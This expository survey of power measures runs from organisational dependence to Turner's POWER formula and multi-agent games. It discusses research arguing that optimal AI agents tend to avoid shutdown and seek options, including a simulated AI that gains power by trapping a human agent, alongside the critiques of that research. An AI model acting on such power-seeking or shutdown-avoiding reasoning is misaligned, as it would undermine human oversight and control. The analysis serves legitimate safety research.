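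In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argue that the original theory combined two different things under the name "interdependence". *Power imbalance* is the gap between two companies' dependence on each other, and *mutual dependence* is how much they depend on each other overall. These correspond closely to Emerson's power advantage and cohesion.

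Suppose we score dependence from 0 to 10, and a parts maker and a car maker each depend on the other at 5. A second parts maker depends on its customer at 9, but the customer depends on it at only 1. Total dependence is 10 in both pairs, but the imbalance is 0 in the first and 8 in the second. The weaker company in the second pair has the most to gain from a merger, but the stronger one already gets good terms and has little reason to give them up.

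Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction on mergers and acquisitions between U.S. public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. A researcher who used only a combined measure could have missed both effects because they work in opposite directions.

Mergers are only indirect evidence of power, though, because companies that trade heavily may merge for other reasons. Ahern and Harford (2014) found that trade between industries predicts mergers between them, and they interpret their results as consistent with *transaction cost* theories, which hold that companies merge when it is cheaper to do business within one firm than to negotiate and enforce contracts between two. These theories could explain why mutual dependence encourages mergers, but they less easily explain why imbalance discourages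 them. If a merger saved enough money, the weaker company could offer the stronger one part of the savings.

### Whose goals the measure needs

Neither Dahl's formula nor Emerson's measure of A's power over B requires information about what A wants, but Emerson's does require information about what B wants. Suppose an AI developer rents nearly all its computing power from one cloud provider and would find it slow and expensive to move. If the provider gets a new owner with different aims but keeps the same data centres and contracts, the developer is just as dependent. If the developer gives up training large models, the provider keeps all its machines but loses most of its power over the developer.

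The power advantage depends partly on the holder's own needs. Suppose the provider's new owner has so many other customers that losing the developer would hardly matter. The provider's power over the developer stays the same, but the developer's power over the provider falls, so the provider's advantage grows. An indifferent owner is in a stronger bargaining position than one who needs the business, even if both control the same things.

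This matters for a legal threshold. A company could try to lower its score for power advantage by exaggerating how much it needs its customers. A score based only on the customers' dependence would be harder to manipulate, because officials could ask the customers what they need and what switching would cost them. Laws that consider whether customers can find a substitute rely mainly on the second of Emerson's two sources of dependence, the lack of alternatives, which officials can estimate from prices, contracts and other suppliers' capacity. Officials would still have to decide how much weight to give the first source, the customer's need for the service, since a customer may have no substitute for a service it could easily do without.

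## Reinforcement learning: power as the average value of one's options

In Emerson's theory, having alternatives protects people from the power of others. Some AI researchers measure power by the alternatives themselves. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives its owner power because it helps with many goals, and a prisoner in chains has little because most goals are out of reach. The paper's measure, POWER, scores a state in a Markov decision process by how well an agent in that state could expect to do if its goal were drawn at random.

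### From value to POWER

A *reward function* gives every state a reward and so represents a goal. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a state is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onward. The obvious way to measure power is to average this value over many reward functions, as we did for a Senate leader who was equally likely to want a bill passed or blocked.

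Turner and colleagues correct this average in two ways. Optimal value includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect, so they subtract that reward. The total also grows without limit as the discount factor, written γ, approaches 1 and later rewards count for almost as much as early ones. They therefore multiply by (1 − γ)/γ:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

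V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in it. The multiplier makes the weights on all future rewards add up to 1. If γ is 0.5, the weights on the next steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. POWER is therefore the average reward per step, weighted toward earlier steps, that an agent would collect by acting optimally.

In their main example, an agent at a junction can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a dead end where it must stay forever. It cannot return to the junction from any of them. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

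At the dead end, the agent collects the same reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them, so it settles in whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so POWER there is 2/3.

The left room has states X and Y, but the agent can stay only in X. From Y it has to go straight back. An agent that starts in X and prefers Y can therefore be in Y only every other step. At steps 1, 3, 5 and so on it gets the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. At steps 2, 4, 6 and so on it gets the reward for X, which averages 1/2. When γ is 0.5, the odd steps have two-thirds of the total weight and the even steps one-third:

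POWER(X) = 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.61

Both rooms have two states, but the left room scores lower because the agent cannot keep one of them.

Each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. With these random rewards, an agent that can reach any of *n* states in one step and stay there has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one state to two adds 1/6, while going from nine to ten adds less than 1/100. POWER also changes little when the agent takes a step it can undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove that their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a patient agent with a γ of 0.99.

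### One goal out, many goals in

The formula does not include the holder's actual goal. If we replace an agent that wants to be in one corner of the right room with one that wants to be in the other corner, POWER is still 2/3.

But the average requires a distribution over goals, meaning a list of possible reward functions and the probability of each. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that changing this distribution can completely change the scores. Suppose we are certain that the dead end has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. The dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the right room has a POWER of 0 because the agent can never leave it to reach the dead end.

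The formula also needs to know how patient the holder is. The dead end and the right room have the same scores for any γ, but X does not. Its POWER is almost 2/3 for an agent that cares about little beyond the next step, and falls towards 7/12 for an agent that cares about all future steps almost equally. Two holders in the same position can therefore have different amounts of POWER even if we average over the same rewards. (An analyst who uses a different measure, empowerment, has to choose a number of steps to look ahead instead.)

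Even independent, uniform rewards reflect a judgement about what a holder might want, because they make every state equally likely to be the best one. If we modelled a company this way, we would assume it was as likely to want to destroy its own offices as to sell a product. A more realistic distribution would give some outcomes more weight than others, and somebody would have to choose those weights, as with Dahl's measure.

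### Shuffling the rewards

The main reply to this problem is that a position with more options than another, in the right sense, has more POWER under most reward distributions. The argument works by shuffling which states get which rewards.

Call the dead end D and the two states in the right room A and B. Suppose the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and compare an agent at D with an agent at A. The agent at D does better only if D gets the 1, so the agent at A does better in two of the three arrangements. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the agent at A does better when D gets the 0, and the two agents tie in the other two arrangements.

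Whatever the three numbers are, the dead end cannot win in more than half of the arrangements. It wins only if D has a higher reward than both A and B. If we then swap the rewards of D and A, A has the highest reward and the right room wins. So each arrangement in which the dead end wins can be paired with a different one in which the right room wins.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one position offers a relabelled copy of everything another position offers, then it has the higher POWER in at least as many arrangements as the other does. This also holds when we shuffle a whole distribution over goals instead of a single reward function. If the distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform rewards do, shuffling changes nothing, so the position with more options has at least as much POWER.

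They use a similar argument to predict behaviour. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can die by moving left into a ghost, after which the game stays on its final screen. Suppose we keep the rules of movement but replace the score with arbitrary rewards. For most arrangements of the rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will not move left, because staying alive lets it reach thousands of other situations. Designers often represent shutting down an AI agent as a dead end too, so for most arrangements such an agent will also avoid shutdown.

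"Most" here means most arrangements when each counts once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to choose good rewards. The theorem therefore supports a claim about a position when we know nothing about its holder's goals, and we have less reason to count every arrangement equally as we learn more about those goals.

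### An agent that cannot find the best policy

POWER assumes that the holder always finds the best policy. This makes the score independent of skill, but sometimes implausible. For example, one policy available to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomically large number of actions. At one state, half of the actions lead to a first outcome and half to a second. At another, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random would soon discover how to get every outcome except the third and fourth.

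They allow for this by replacing the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow. The table gives the resulting scores with uniform random rewards.

| Agent | State with two easy outcomes | State with one easy and two hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Can find every action | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Cannot find the two hidden actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Replacing one agent with the other reverses the ranking of the two positions, even though the environment and the distribution over goals stay the same. The corrected measure is more realistic, but it depends on the agent's skill. Lyndon Johnson could score higher than Mike Mansfield in the same office, and a company whose directors cannot agree on anything could score low even if it could do a great deal under a united board.

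*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the theorems to agents that do not act optimally. A decision-maker tends to keep its options open if it is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes. But this result does not provide a way to compare the power of two holders who differ in skill.

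### What counts as a separate state

The scores also depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland can be large enough to contain a copy of everything either room offers, so by the shuffling argument most arrangements of rewards favour going there.

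If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can move to any of them or stay put, POWER there is 9/10 with independent uniform rewards, compared with 2/3 in the right room. Yet an agent in Dreamland has no more influence over the rest of the world than a switched-off agent.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland, designers could deal with the danger of power-seeking by telling the agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, we can no longer learn much by counting states, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

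The second possibility matters more for measuring power. We can correct the score by giving all nine states the same random reward, which brings Dreamland's POWER back down to 1/2. But this requires deciding that the differences between the states do not matter. Garrett and Tsebelis made a similar complaint about power indices. If a law used a measure like POWER, a company could argue for a lower score by merging outcomes that its regulator had counted separately.

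### Having power and seeking it

Most of the criticism concerns the inference from the claim that power would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will try to get it. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of his goals, but that he is not likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent seeks power depends on what it would have to give up, its chance of success and its alternatives, as well as on how useful power would be.

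Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent usually has several goals at once. Money would help with most of them, but a person who also cares about fairness and the law will not rob a bank for it. Thorstad disputes the argument that advanced AI systems will seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. That argument requires that agents want a catastrophic amount of power, but the theorems show only that keeping options open is the better strategy for many goals.

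The shuffling argument is a particularly weak guide to what a given agent will do. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but this does not mean that the person nearly became one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most arrangements of the values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a count of possible goals would likewise not determine how an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values behaves.

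Whether actual AI systems are like this person depends on how well training gives them the intended goals, and none of these theorems model that. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also show that the action leading to more POWER is not always the one an agent is more likely to want. In one example, if the agent's goal is chosen at random, an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is the best choice with probability 1/3, while an action that leads to a POWER of 2/3 is the best choice with probability 2/3.

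Gallow tests the step by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out what it would choose. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different results, good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected value is usually middling. An act with a nearly certain result is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

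When choices come in sequence, Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. The two biases can conflict because, as he notes in an online comment, an early move that keeps more options open is part of more of the available plans, but those plans tend to be less predictable. He says he does not know which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

These objections are strong against using POWER to forecast behaviour, but much weaker against using it to compare positions. A measure independent of the holder's goals is supposed to leave out whether the holder wants to use the position, as Braham and Holler argued about voting power.

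Gallow objects to the measure itself. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's own ends without drawbacks, it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles without drawbacks would be. If we define it as having more options, it may not be useful at all. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more options than other people may cause resentment. POWER avoids the first problem because it is calculated over many possible ends. It deals with the second only if the modeller includes the time and effort of deciding and other people's reactions.

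### Ranking positions without an average

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to say as much as possible about power without choosing a particular distribution over goals. He describes a position by its *lotteries*. A lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome, and a position offers one lottery for each strategy its holder could follow. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries, and he defines "wider" in four ways.

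To test each definition, he considers an agent whose goals we know almost nothing about. We assume only that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes, and that it could have any pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes. The agent must choose between positions A and B.

| Definition | A has more power than B if | Probability that the agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
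| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More than 1/2 |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie inside A's range, away from its edges | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A's range contains a relabelled copy of B's, and more | At least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's range lies inside A's, away from its edges | More than 1/2 |

When A's lotteries include all of B's, the agent can choose at A whatever it would choose at B, so A is never worse. For some goals, one of A's extra lotteries is strictly better. The agent chooses A for those goals and tosses a coin when the positions are equally good, so it chooses A more than half the time.

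Interiority rules out ties because, whatever lottery the agent likes best at B, A offers one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An all-purpose resource such as money can have this effect if it improves the holder's chances whatever their goal.

Permuted inclusion ranks more positions, but we learn less about each pair. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora are candidates for a job. In position B, the holder cannot affect their chances, which are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In position A, the holder can choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the names Ann and Ben, B's only lottery becomes one of A's, so A has more power by this definition. But an agent will choose B if they prefer Ann to Ben and A if they prefer Ben to Ann, so the extra option does not make the agent any more likely to choose A.

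Gaining information counts as gaining power under the simplest definition. An official who reads a free report can still do anything they could have done before, and can also base their actions on what it says. Staying alive counts too, if a living agent could produce the same results as its own death by doing nothing. But Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will seldom rank the options in a real decision, because most choices give something up.

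### What every measure has to agree on

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a paper about people who rely on an AI for advice, uses the same inclusion order for Markov decision processes. One position has at least as much power as another if its holder can bring about every future that the other's holder can. Equivalently, its optimal value is at least as high for *every* goal.

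The equivalence explains why the order needs no distribution over goals. If A is at least as good as B for every goal, it is at least as good on any average of them. More generally, call a measure of power *monotone* if it never falls when a holder gains futures and loses none. When the inclusion order ranks one position above another, no monotone measure reverses that ranking, although some may score the two as equal. Two monotone measures can rank a pair of positions in opposite ways only if the inclusion order does not rank that pair. Oberman's example of such a pair is a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel, since each can do things that the other cannot.

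The inclusion order does not rank most of the rooms in Turner and colleagues' example against each other. The right room has a POWER of 2/3 and the dead end 1/2, but an agent in the right room cannot get to the dead end, so it lacks some of the futures that the dead end offers. This is why a distribution that rewards only the dead end can reverse the ranking. If we leave out the present state, as POWER does, the inclusion order ranks the junction above the dead end, because an agent at the junction can enter the dead end on its next step. To rank the right room above the dead end, we have to treat different states as interchangeable, as relabelling does.

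Even the inclusion order depends on how we describe outcomes. Gallow argues that a realistic description should include which act the agent chose, since the agent might care about that. For example, an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to spend time on anything else. But if "getting a job through a friend" and "getting the same job through an advertisement" are different outcomes, then positions that lead to them never have an outcome in common, so neither can include the other. Inclusion ranks positions only if we ignore some differences in how the holder reaches a result.

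The order does not remove the assumption about skill either. Under it, a future counts as available if some policy leads there, whether or not the holder could find that policy. If we count only the policies a holder can find, a more capable holder may have futures available that a less capable holder of the same office lacks.

For regulating power, the inclusion order is better suited to tracking one holder over time than to comparing two. If a company gains access to more computing hardware and loses nothing, its power has not fallen on any monotone measure. If it paid for the hardware with money it could have spent on something else, the order may not rank its positions before and after the purchase. The order will almost never rank two companies with different products, contracts and staff, just as it does not rank Oberman's rich and poor people.

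### Two offices that no goal-free scale can rank

Tarsney proves that this problem has no general solution. No complete ranking of positions ensures that an agent whose goals we do not know is always at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one.

His proof uses two positions, which we can describe with the three candidates. In the *striking office*, the holder removes one candidate, and a coin toss decides between the other two. In the *promoting office*, the holder chooses one candidate, who then has a 3/5 chance of getting the job, while the others have a 1/5 chance each. Neither office includes the other, because only the striking office can reduce a candidate's chance to zero and only the promoting office can raise one above 1/2. Relabelling the candidates does not change this, because both offices already treat all three alike.

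Suppose the holder values the best candidate at 1 and the worst at 0. The table shows how well two holders could do in each office, followed by the average when values are drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

| Holder | Striking office | Promoting office |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two candidates equally and dislikes the third | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wants one candidate and dislikes the other two equally | 0.5 | 0.6 |
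| Average over uniform random values | 0.625 | 0.6 |

The striking office is better for a holder whose second choice is worth more than a third of the way from the worst candidate to the best. Such a holder is easy enough to please that it is enough to keep out the one bad candidate. Holders who are harder to please do better in the promoting office.

With uniform rewards, the promoting office has the lower POWER, 0.6 against 0.625, because a uniform distribution happens to contain more holders who are easy to please in this sense. If most possible holders have one favourite and no interest in the rest, the promoting office scores higher. Both distributions can treat Ann, Ben and Cora alike, so being impartial between outcomes is not enough to settle which office is more powerful. We also need to know whether holders tend to find many outcomes acceptable or few.

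A legislature that bases a threshold on a general measure of power cannot leave such pairs unranked, because the threshold has to place every company on one side or the other. The legislature must either assume something about what companies might want or decide in advance which abilities concern it. For instance, if it cares only about the ability to keep a candidate out, the striking office clearly has more power.

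The problem matters less near the top of the scale. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the inclusion order, a position with absolute power ranks above every position without it, so its holder could not do better in another position, however unusual their goals. Something close to absolute power would be almost as attractive. If future AI agents have a real chance of getting that much power, we can still predict that many of them would want it, despite the gaps in the ranking. If they instead live among many other powerful agents, as people do now, we will be able to predict much less from the ranking.

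All of these measures take the behaviour of other agents as given. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would agree to different toppings if any one of them suggested it. Each could therefore get any pizza, so they all have absolute power over the order at the same time. If one of them started to insist on mushrooms, the others would lose that power.

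## Games with several players: power when others respond

Each friend's power in Tarsney's example depends on how the others would react to a suggestion. A Markov decision process treats such reactions as fixed, so the present state determines what an agent can achieve. If the others choose for themselves, an agent in the same state may be able to achieve almost anything or almost nothing, so a measure of power needs an assumption about what the others will do.

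### Help, opposition and fixed plans

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, 2021) uses the example of a team project to compare three assumptions about how other players respond. If your teammates do whatever you want, you get the best result the whole team could produce for you. If they do everything they can to stop you, you get the worst. In most teams, people pursue their own aims, so the third approach is to take their plans as given and ask how well you could do by choosing only your own actions.

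These assumptions give very different answers even in a game as simple as matching pennies. Alice and Bob each put down a coin without seeing the other's. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

| What Bob does | The most Alice can expect |
|---|---|
| Helps her | 1 |
| Opposes her after seeing her coin | −1 |
| Opposes her without seeing her coin | 0 |
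| Always plays heads | 1 |

Alice can get an average of 0 against a hostile Bob by tossing her coin, which leaves him nothing to predict.

Nearly everyone is powerful if we assume that everyone else helps them. If we instead assume that everyone else opposes them, we don't need to know how other people actually behave, but we find very little power anywhere. Mike Mansfield, for example, could have guaranteed almost nothing against 99 hostile senators. Turner writes in a comment on the post that defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts seemed promising at first but was not quite right. Stavrianos and Turner therefore take the other players' strategies as given, though another commenter pointed out that somebody then has to find out what those strategies are.

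*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) combines these assumptions. It assumes that a person acts as if an AI system might do whatever is worst for them, then scores how well those actions would work given the AI's real policy and the expected behaviour of other people.

### The constant-sum theorem

To define POWER among several players, Stavrianos and Turner draw each player's goal at random and fix a *strategy profile*, written σ, which lists what every player would do for each goal they might have. Player i's POWER is then:

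POWER(i, σ) = average over i's possible goals of [the highest reward i can expect from any action, if the others follow σ]

The formula leaves out player i's own strategy. Playing badly therefore does not lower your POWER, but other people playing well can.

Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a *constant-sum* game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The total is exactly c if and only if the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

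The proof is short. Let U(i) be the reward that player i actually expects under σ. The best available action does at least as well as whatever i's strategy picks, so POWER(i, σ) ≥ U(i). Adding this up over all players gives:

sum of POWER(i, σ) ≥ sum of U(i) = c

The last step holds because the rewards add up to c in every outcome, so they also add up to c on average. The two sums are equal only if POWER(i, σ) = U(i) for every player. That means nobody could gain by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Any excess over c is the total of what each player could still gain by switching.

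In matching pennies, c is 0.

| Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Tosses the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses the coin | Tosses the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both always play heads, Alice wins. But Bob could win by switching to tails, so both have a POWER of 1. If Bob becomes more skilled by learning to toss his coin, Alice's POWER falls from 1 to 0, although her options and strategy have not changed. Bob's POWER stays at 1 until Alice improves too.

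Turner had expected the total to be constant and at first did not believe the theorem. A chess game between two beginners makes it more intuitive. Either player could win from the opening position by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so both have the power to win even though only one of them will.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that total POWER is then highest when everybody plays worst. He suggested also measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would misleadingly make a varying quantity constant. The disagreement resembles the one between power as influence and power as a share of a prize. If we score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, Alice and Bob each have half the total when both always play heads. When only Bob learns to toss his coin, his share rises to two-thirds, which reflects his advantage. When both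 toss, the shares are equal again, so we can't tell from them that each player has lost the chance to exploit the other.

Turner's measure is coherent, but adding up the players' POWER does not give the power they have together. Alice's POWER is calculated with Bob's strategy held fixed, and Bob's is calculated with Alice's held fixed. An official who added up the POWER of every company in an industry would therefore count opportunities that the companies could not all take.

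The theorem also applies only to players with opposed interests. In a two-player constant-sum game, whatever Alice gains Bob loses, so giving Alice a new goal means giving Bob the opposite one. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that at the opposite extreme, where players have identical goals, total POWER equals the most it could be if they all helped one another. A sequel, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), treats the two extremes as limiting cases of one relationship.

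But shared goals do not guarantee high POWER under every set of strategies. Suppose two friends want to meet. For each of them, meeting at the café is worth 2, meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If both habitually go to the station, neither can do better by changing plans alone. Each then has a POWER of 1, but would have 2 if both habitually went to the café.

### What a group can force

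Researchers who assume opposition usually ask what a group can guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced *effectivity functions* in 1982 to study voting in committees. An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes within which it can keep the result. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, built a formal logic on the same idea. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in words is:

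A coalition can force a set of outcomes X if its members have a joint plan that guarantees an outcome in X, whatever moves everyone else makes.

Here the coalition has to choose its plan without knowing the others' moves. If it can wait and reply to them, the order of the two phrases changes:

A coalition can force X in reply if, **for every** combination of moves by everyone else, **there is** a joint move by its members that puts the outcome in X.

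In matching pennies, Bob wins if his coin doesn't match Alice's. He cannot force a win if he moves without seeing her coin, but he can win every time if he sees it first. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* and find that moving later never reduces what a coalition can force. They also show that, for the results their logic covers, knowing the others' strategies is equivalent to moving after them. Someone who gets better at predicting other people can therefore force more outcomes without gaining any money, votes or hardware.

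Defining power as what a coalition can force makes it independent of the members' goals and of how others actually behave, but leaves out power that works through other people's interests. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Turner observes that one driver can bully the other into swerving by convincingly threatening to tear off their own steering wheel. This does not count as forcing under either definition, since the other driver could still choose to crash. Braham and Holler would accept that result, because the other driver is unwilling to crash, not unable to. To learn which driver usually gets their way, an observer would need Napel and Widgrén's approach.

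### Why members' powers do not add up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies effectivity to the 1958 Council of Ministers. When the Council voted on a Commission proposal, no single country could force any result. If France voted against a proposal, the other five countries had 13 votes and needed 12 to pass it. The table shows what some coalitions could do.

| Coalition | Votes | Can force rejection | Can force adoption |
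|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | No | No |
| France and Luxembourg | 5 | No | No |
| France and Belgium | 6 | Yes | No |
| France and Germany | 8 | Yes | No |
| France, Germany and Italy | 12 | Yes | Yes |

If we added up what each member could force alone, no coalition in the table would have any power. The order of moves does not matter here, because a coalition that can get a proposal adopted whatever the others do can have all its members vote yes without waiting to see the other votes.

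Adding up members' powers can also overstate the group's power. When Alice and Bob both always play heads, their POWER adds up to 2, but their rewards always add up to 0, even if they work together.

*Beyond Ability* includes the result that a coalition never loses power by gaining members. If France and Belgium have a plan that works whatever Germany does, it still works when Germany joins them. But this assumes that the members can agree on a joint plan and carry it out. Three strangers with enough votes have the same effectivity as three allies with those votes, so effectivity does not settle Simpson's dispute with Lovett and Pettit over when a group can act.

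### A human and an AI in a maze

Most agents have goals that are neither identical nor exactly opposed. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two simulated agents with independent goals, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The agents move around a maze of 31 cells, and each agent's goal assigns a random reward to each of the 961 (31 × 31) possible pairs of positions.

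Harris and Suo first trained the human agent for many different goals while the AI pursued nothing. They then froze the human's policies and trained the AI to get as much reward as it could given those policies. They assumed that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than humans that humans would barely seem to change. The AI's POWER at a pair of positions is the average reward it can get with its best policy. The human's POWER is the average reward its frozen policy gets once the trained AI is acting.

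Even when the two agents' goals were independent, pairs of positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The human had the most POWER when it was at a junction and the AI was at a dead end. In one example, with the human in the same cell, its POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.653 when the AI was at a junction instead of in a corridor. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions, where −1 would mean that one always falls at a constant rate as the other rises.

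| Agents' discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could not share a cell, they could block each other's way. This made short-sighted agents' interests less opposed, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart, but it made far-sighted agents' interests more opposed. The AI had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9. A more patient AI therefore has a kind of power over the human that would not benefit a less patient AI in the same cell.

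On a smaller grid of nine cells, agents with identical goals had identical POWER at every pair of positions. When the agents sometimes had identical goals and sometimes independent ones, the correlation between their POWER stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. That figure depends on the grid and on how the experimenters mixed the goals, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how closely a real AI's goals need to match ours.

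Because the rewards depend on both positions, each agent usually cares where the other one is, even when they can walk through each other. If each cared only about its own position, the AI could affect the human only by blocking its way. The trapped human is therefore better evidence of competition for positions than the negative correlations in the first column. The human in this design also cannot adapt to the AI. If it could choose a new best response, as Stavrianos and Turner's definition allows, its POWER would be at least as high everywhere.

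Turner has since added a warning to his post with Stavrianos that treating a reward function as a goal is a misconception about how AI training works. Rewards shape a system during training, but the system may not end up pursuing them. Like Gallow's and Thorstad's objections, this warning applies more to forecasts of behaviour than to comparisons of positions.

### Penalising power over teammates

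Cooperating agents can be dangerously exposed to one another even when they all want the same thing. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent, j, could hurt another, i, with a single hostile move:

power of j over i = i's expected reward if everyone acts as usual − i's expected reward if j makes the worst possible move for i once, and everyone then acts as usual

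They then train each agent to maximise its reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets how much the agent should give up for safety. Suppose two players get 3 each by cooperating, but either could attack and leave a cooperating partner with 0. A player can also defend, which guarantees 2. Cooperating is worth 3 − 3λ after the penalty, so a player should defend when λ is above 1/3.

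The penalty has to apply in every state, not just at the start. Otherwise, once a teammate made a hostile move, the others would have no further reason to limit its power and might rely on it more than before.

Li and Dennis tested this in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two agents make soup. The agents share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. They make the most soup, nine servings, when one uses the shared pot and the other uses a private one. But the agent using the private pot walks past the shared pot and can ruin the soup in it by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can interfere with the other. In Emerson's terms, the private pot gives each agent an alternative.

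When Li and Dennis added the penalty directly to the agents' rewards, the agents lost about 10 percent of their reward from making soup, and each agent's power over the other fell by about 60 percent. In another version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points. When the agents were trained only to make soup, one agent's power over the other averaged about 140,000, summed over a game, and the other's averaged about 240,000. With the penalty, both figures fell below 140, and the agents again lost about 10 percent of their reward.

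Li and Dennis also tried occasionally replacing a teammate's move with a hostile one during training. This worked in the ordinary kitchen. In the explosive kitchen, they used hostile moves only about once in 10,000 steps, which was too rare for the agents to reliably learn to guard against them.

The measure does not depend on whether a teammate wants to do harm, so a friendly teammate and a hostile one that normally behaves the same way would get the same score. But it does not capture harm that takes several hostile moves, a case Li and Dennis leave for future work. With more than two agents, they average the power that each of the others has over a given agent. This average is the same whether one teammate could take 4 points from the agent and three others none, or all four could take 1 point each, so it does not show how concentrated power is. It can also miss coalitions. If either of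 two suppliers could provide everything an agent needs, neither has power over it alone, but together they could stop its work.

### Replacing one language model with another

Li and Dennis trained their agents together for particular roles. Developers can now fill a team's roles with ready-made language models, and the choice of model affects who has influence. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports experiments in which models from seven families played naming games, where agents try to settle on a shared name when no answer is correct. In groups that mixed stronger and weaker models, the stronger model's choice took over. The paper's explanation is that models tend to repeat the most common name in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. It is still unclear whether anyone can measure this tendency before putting the models together.

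Network position is also an unreliable guide to influence among language models. Earlier theories of social networks assumed that agents take account of everything their contacts tell them. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that language models do not, because they have limited attention. It therefore models what an agent could see separately from what influenced it. In the bargaining experiments, the network and its rules were enough to predict which position would be stronger, though not by how much. To predict influence among language models, an observer would also need to know which model occupied each position and what it paid attention to.

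### Helping one person at another's expense

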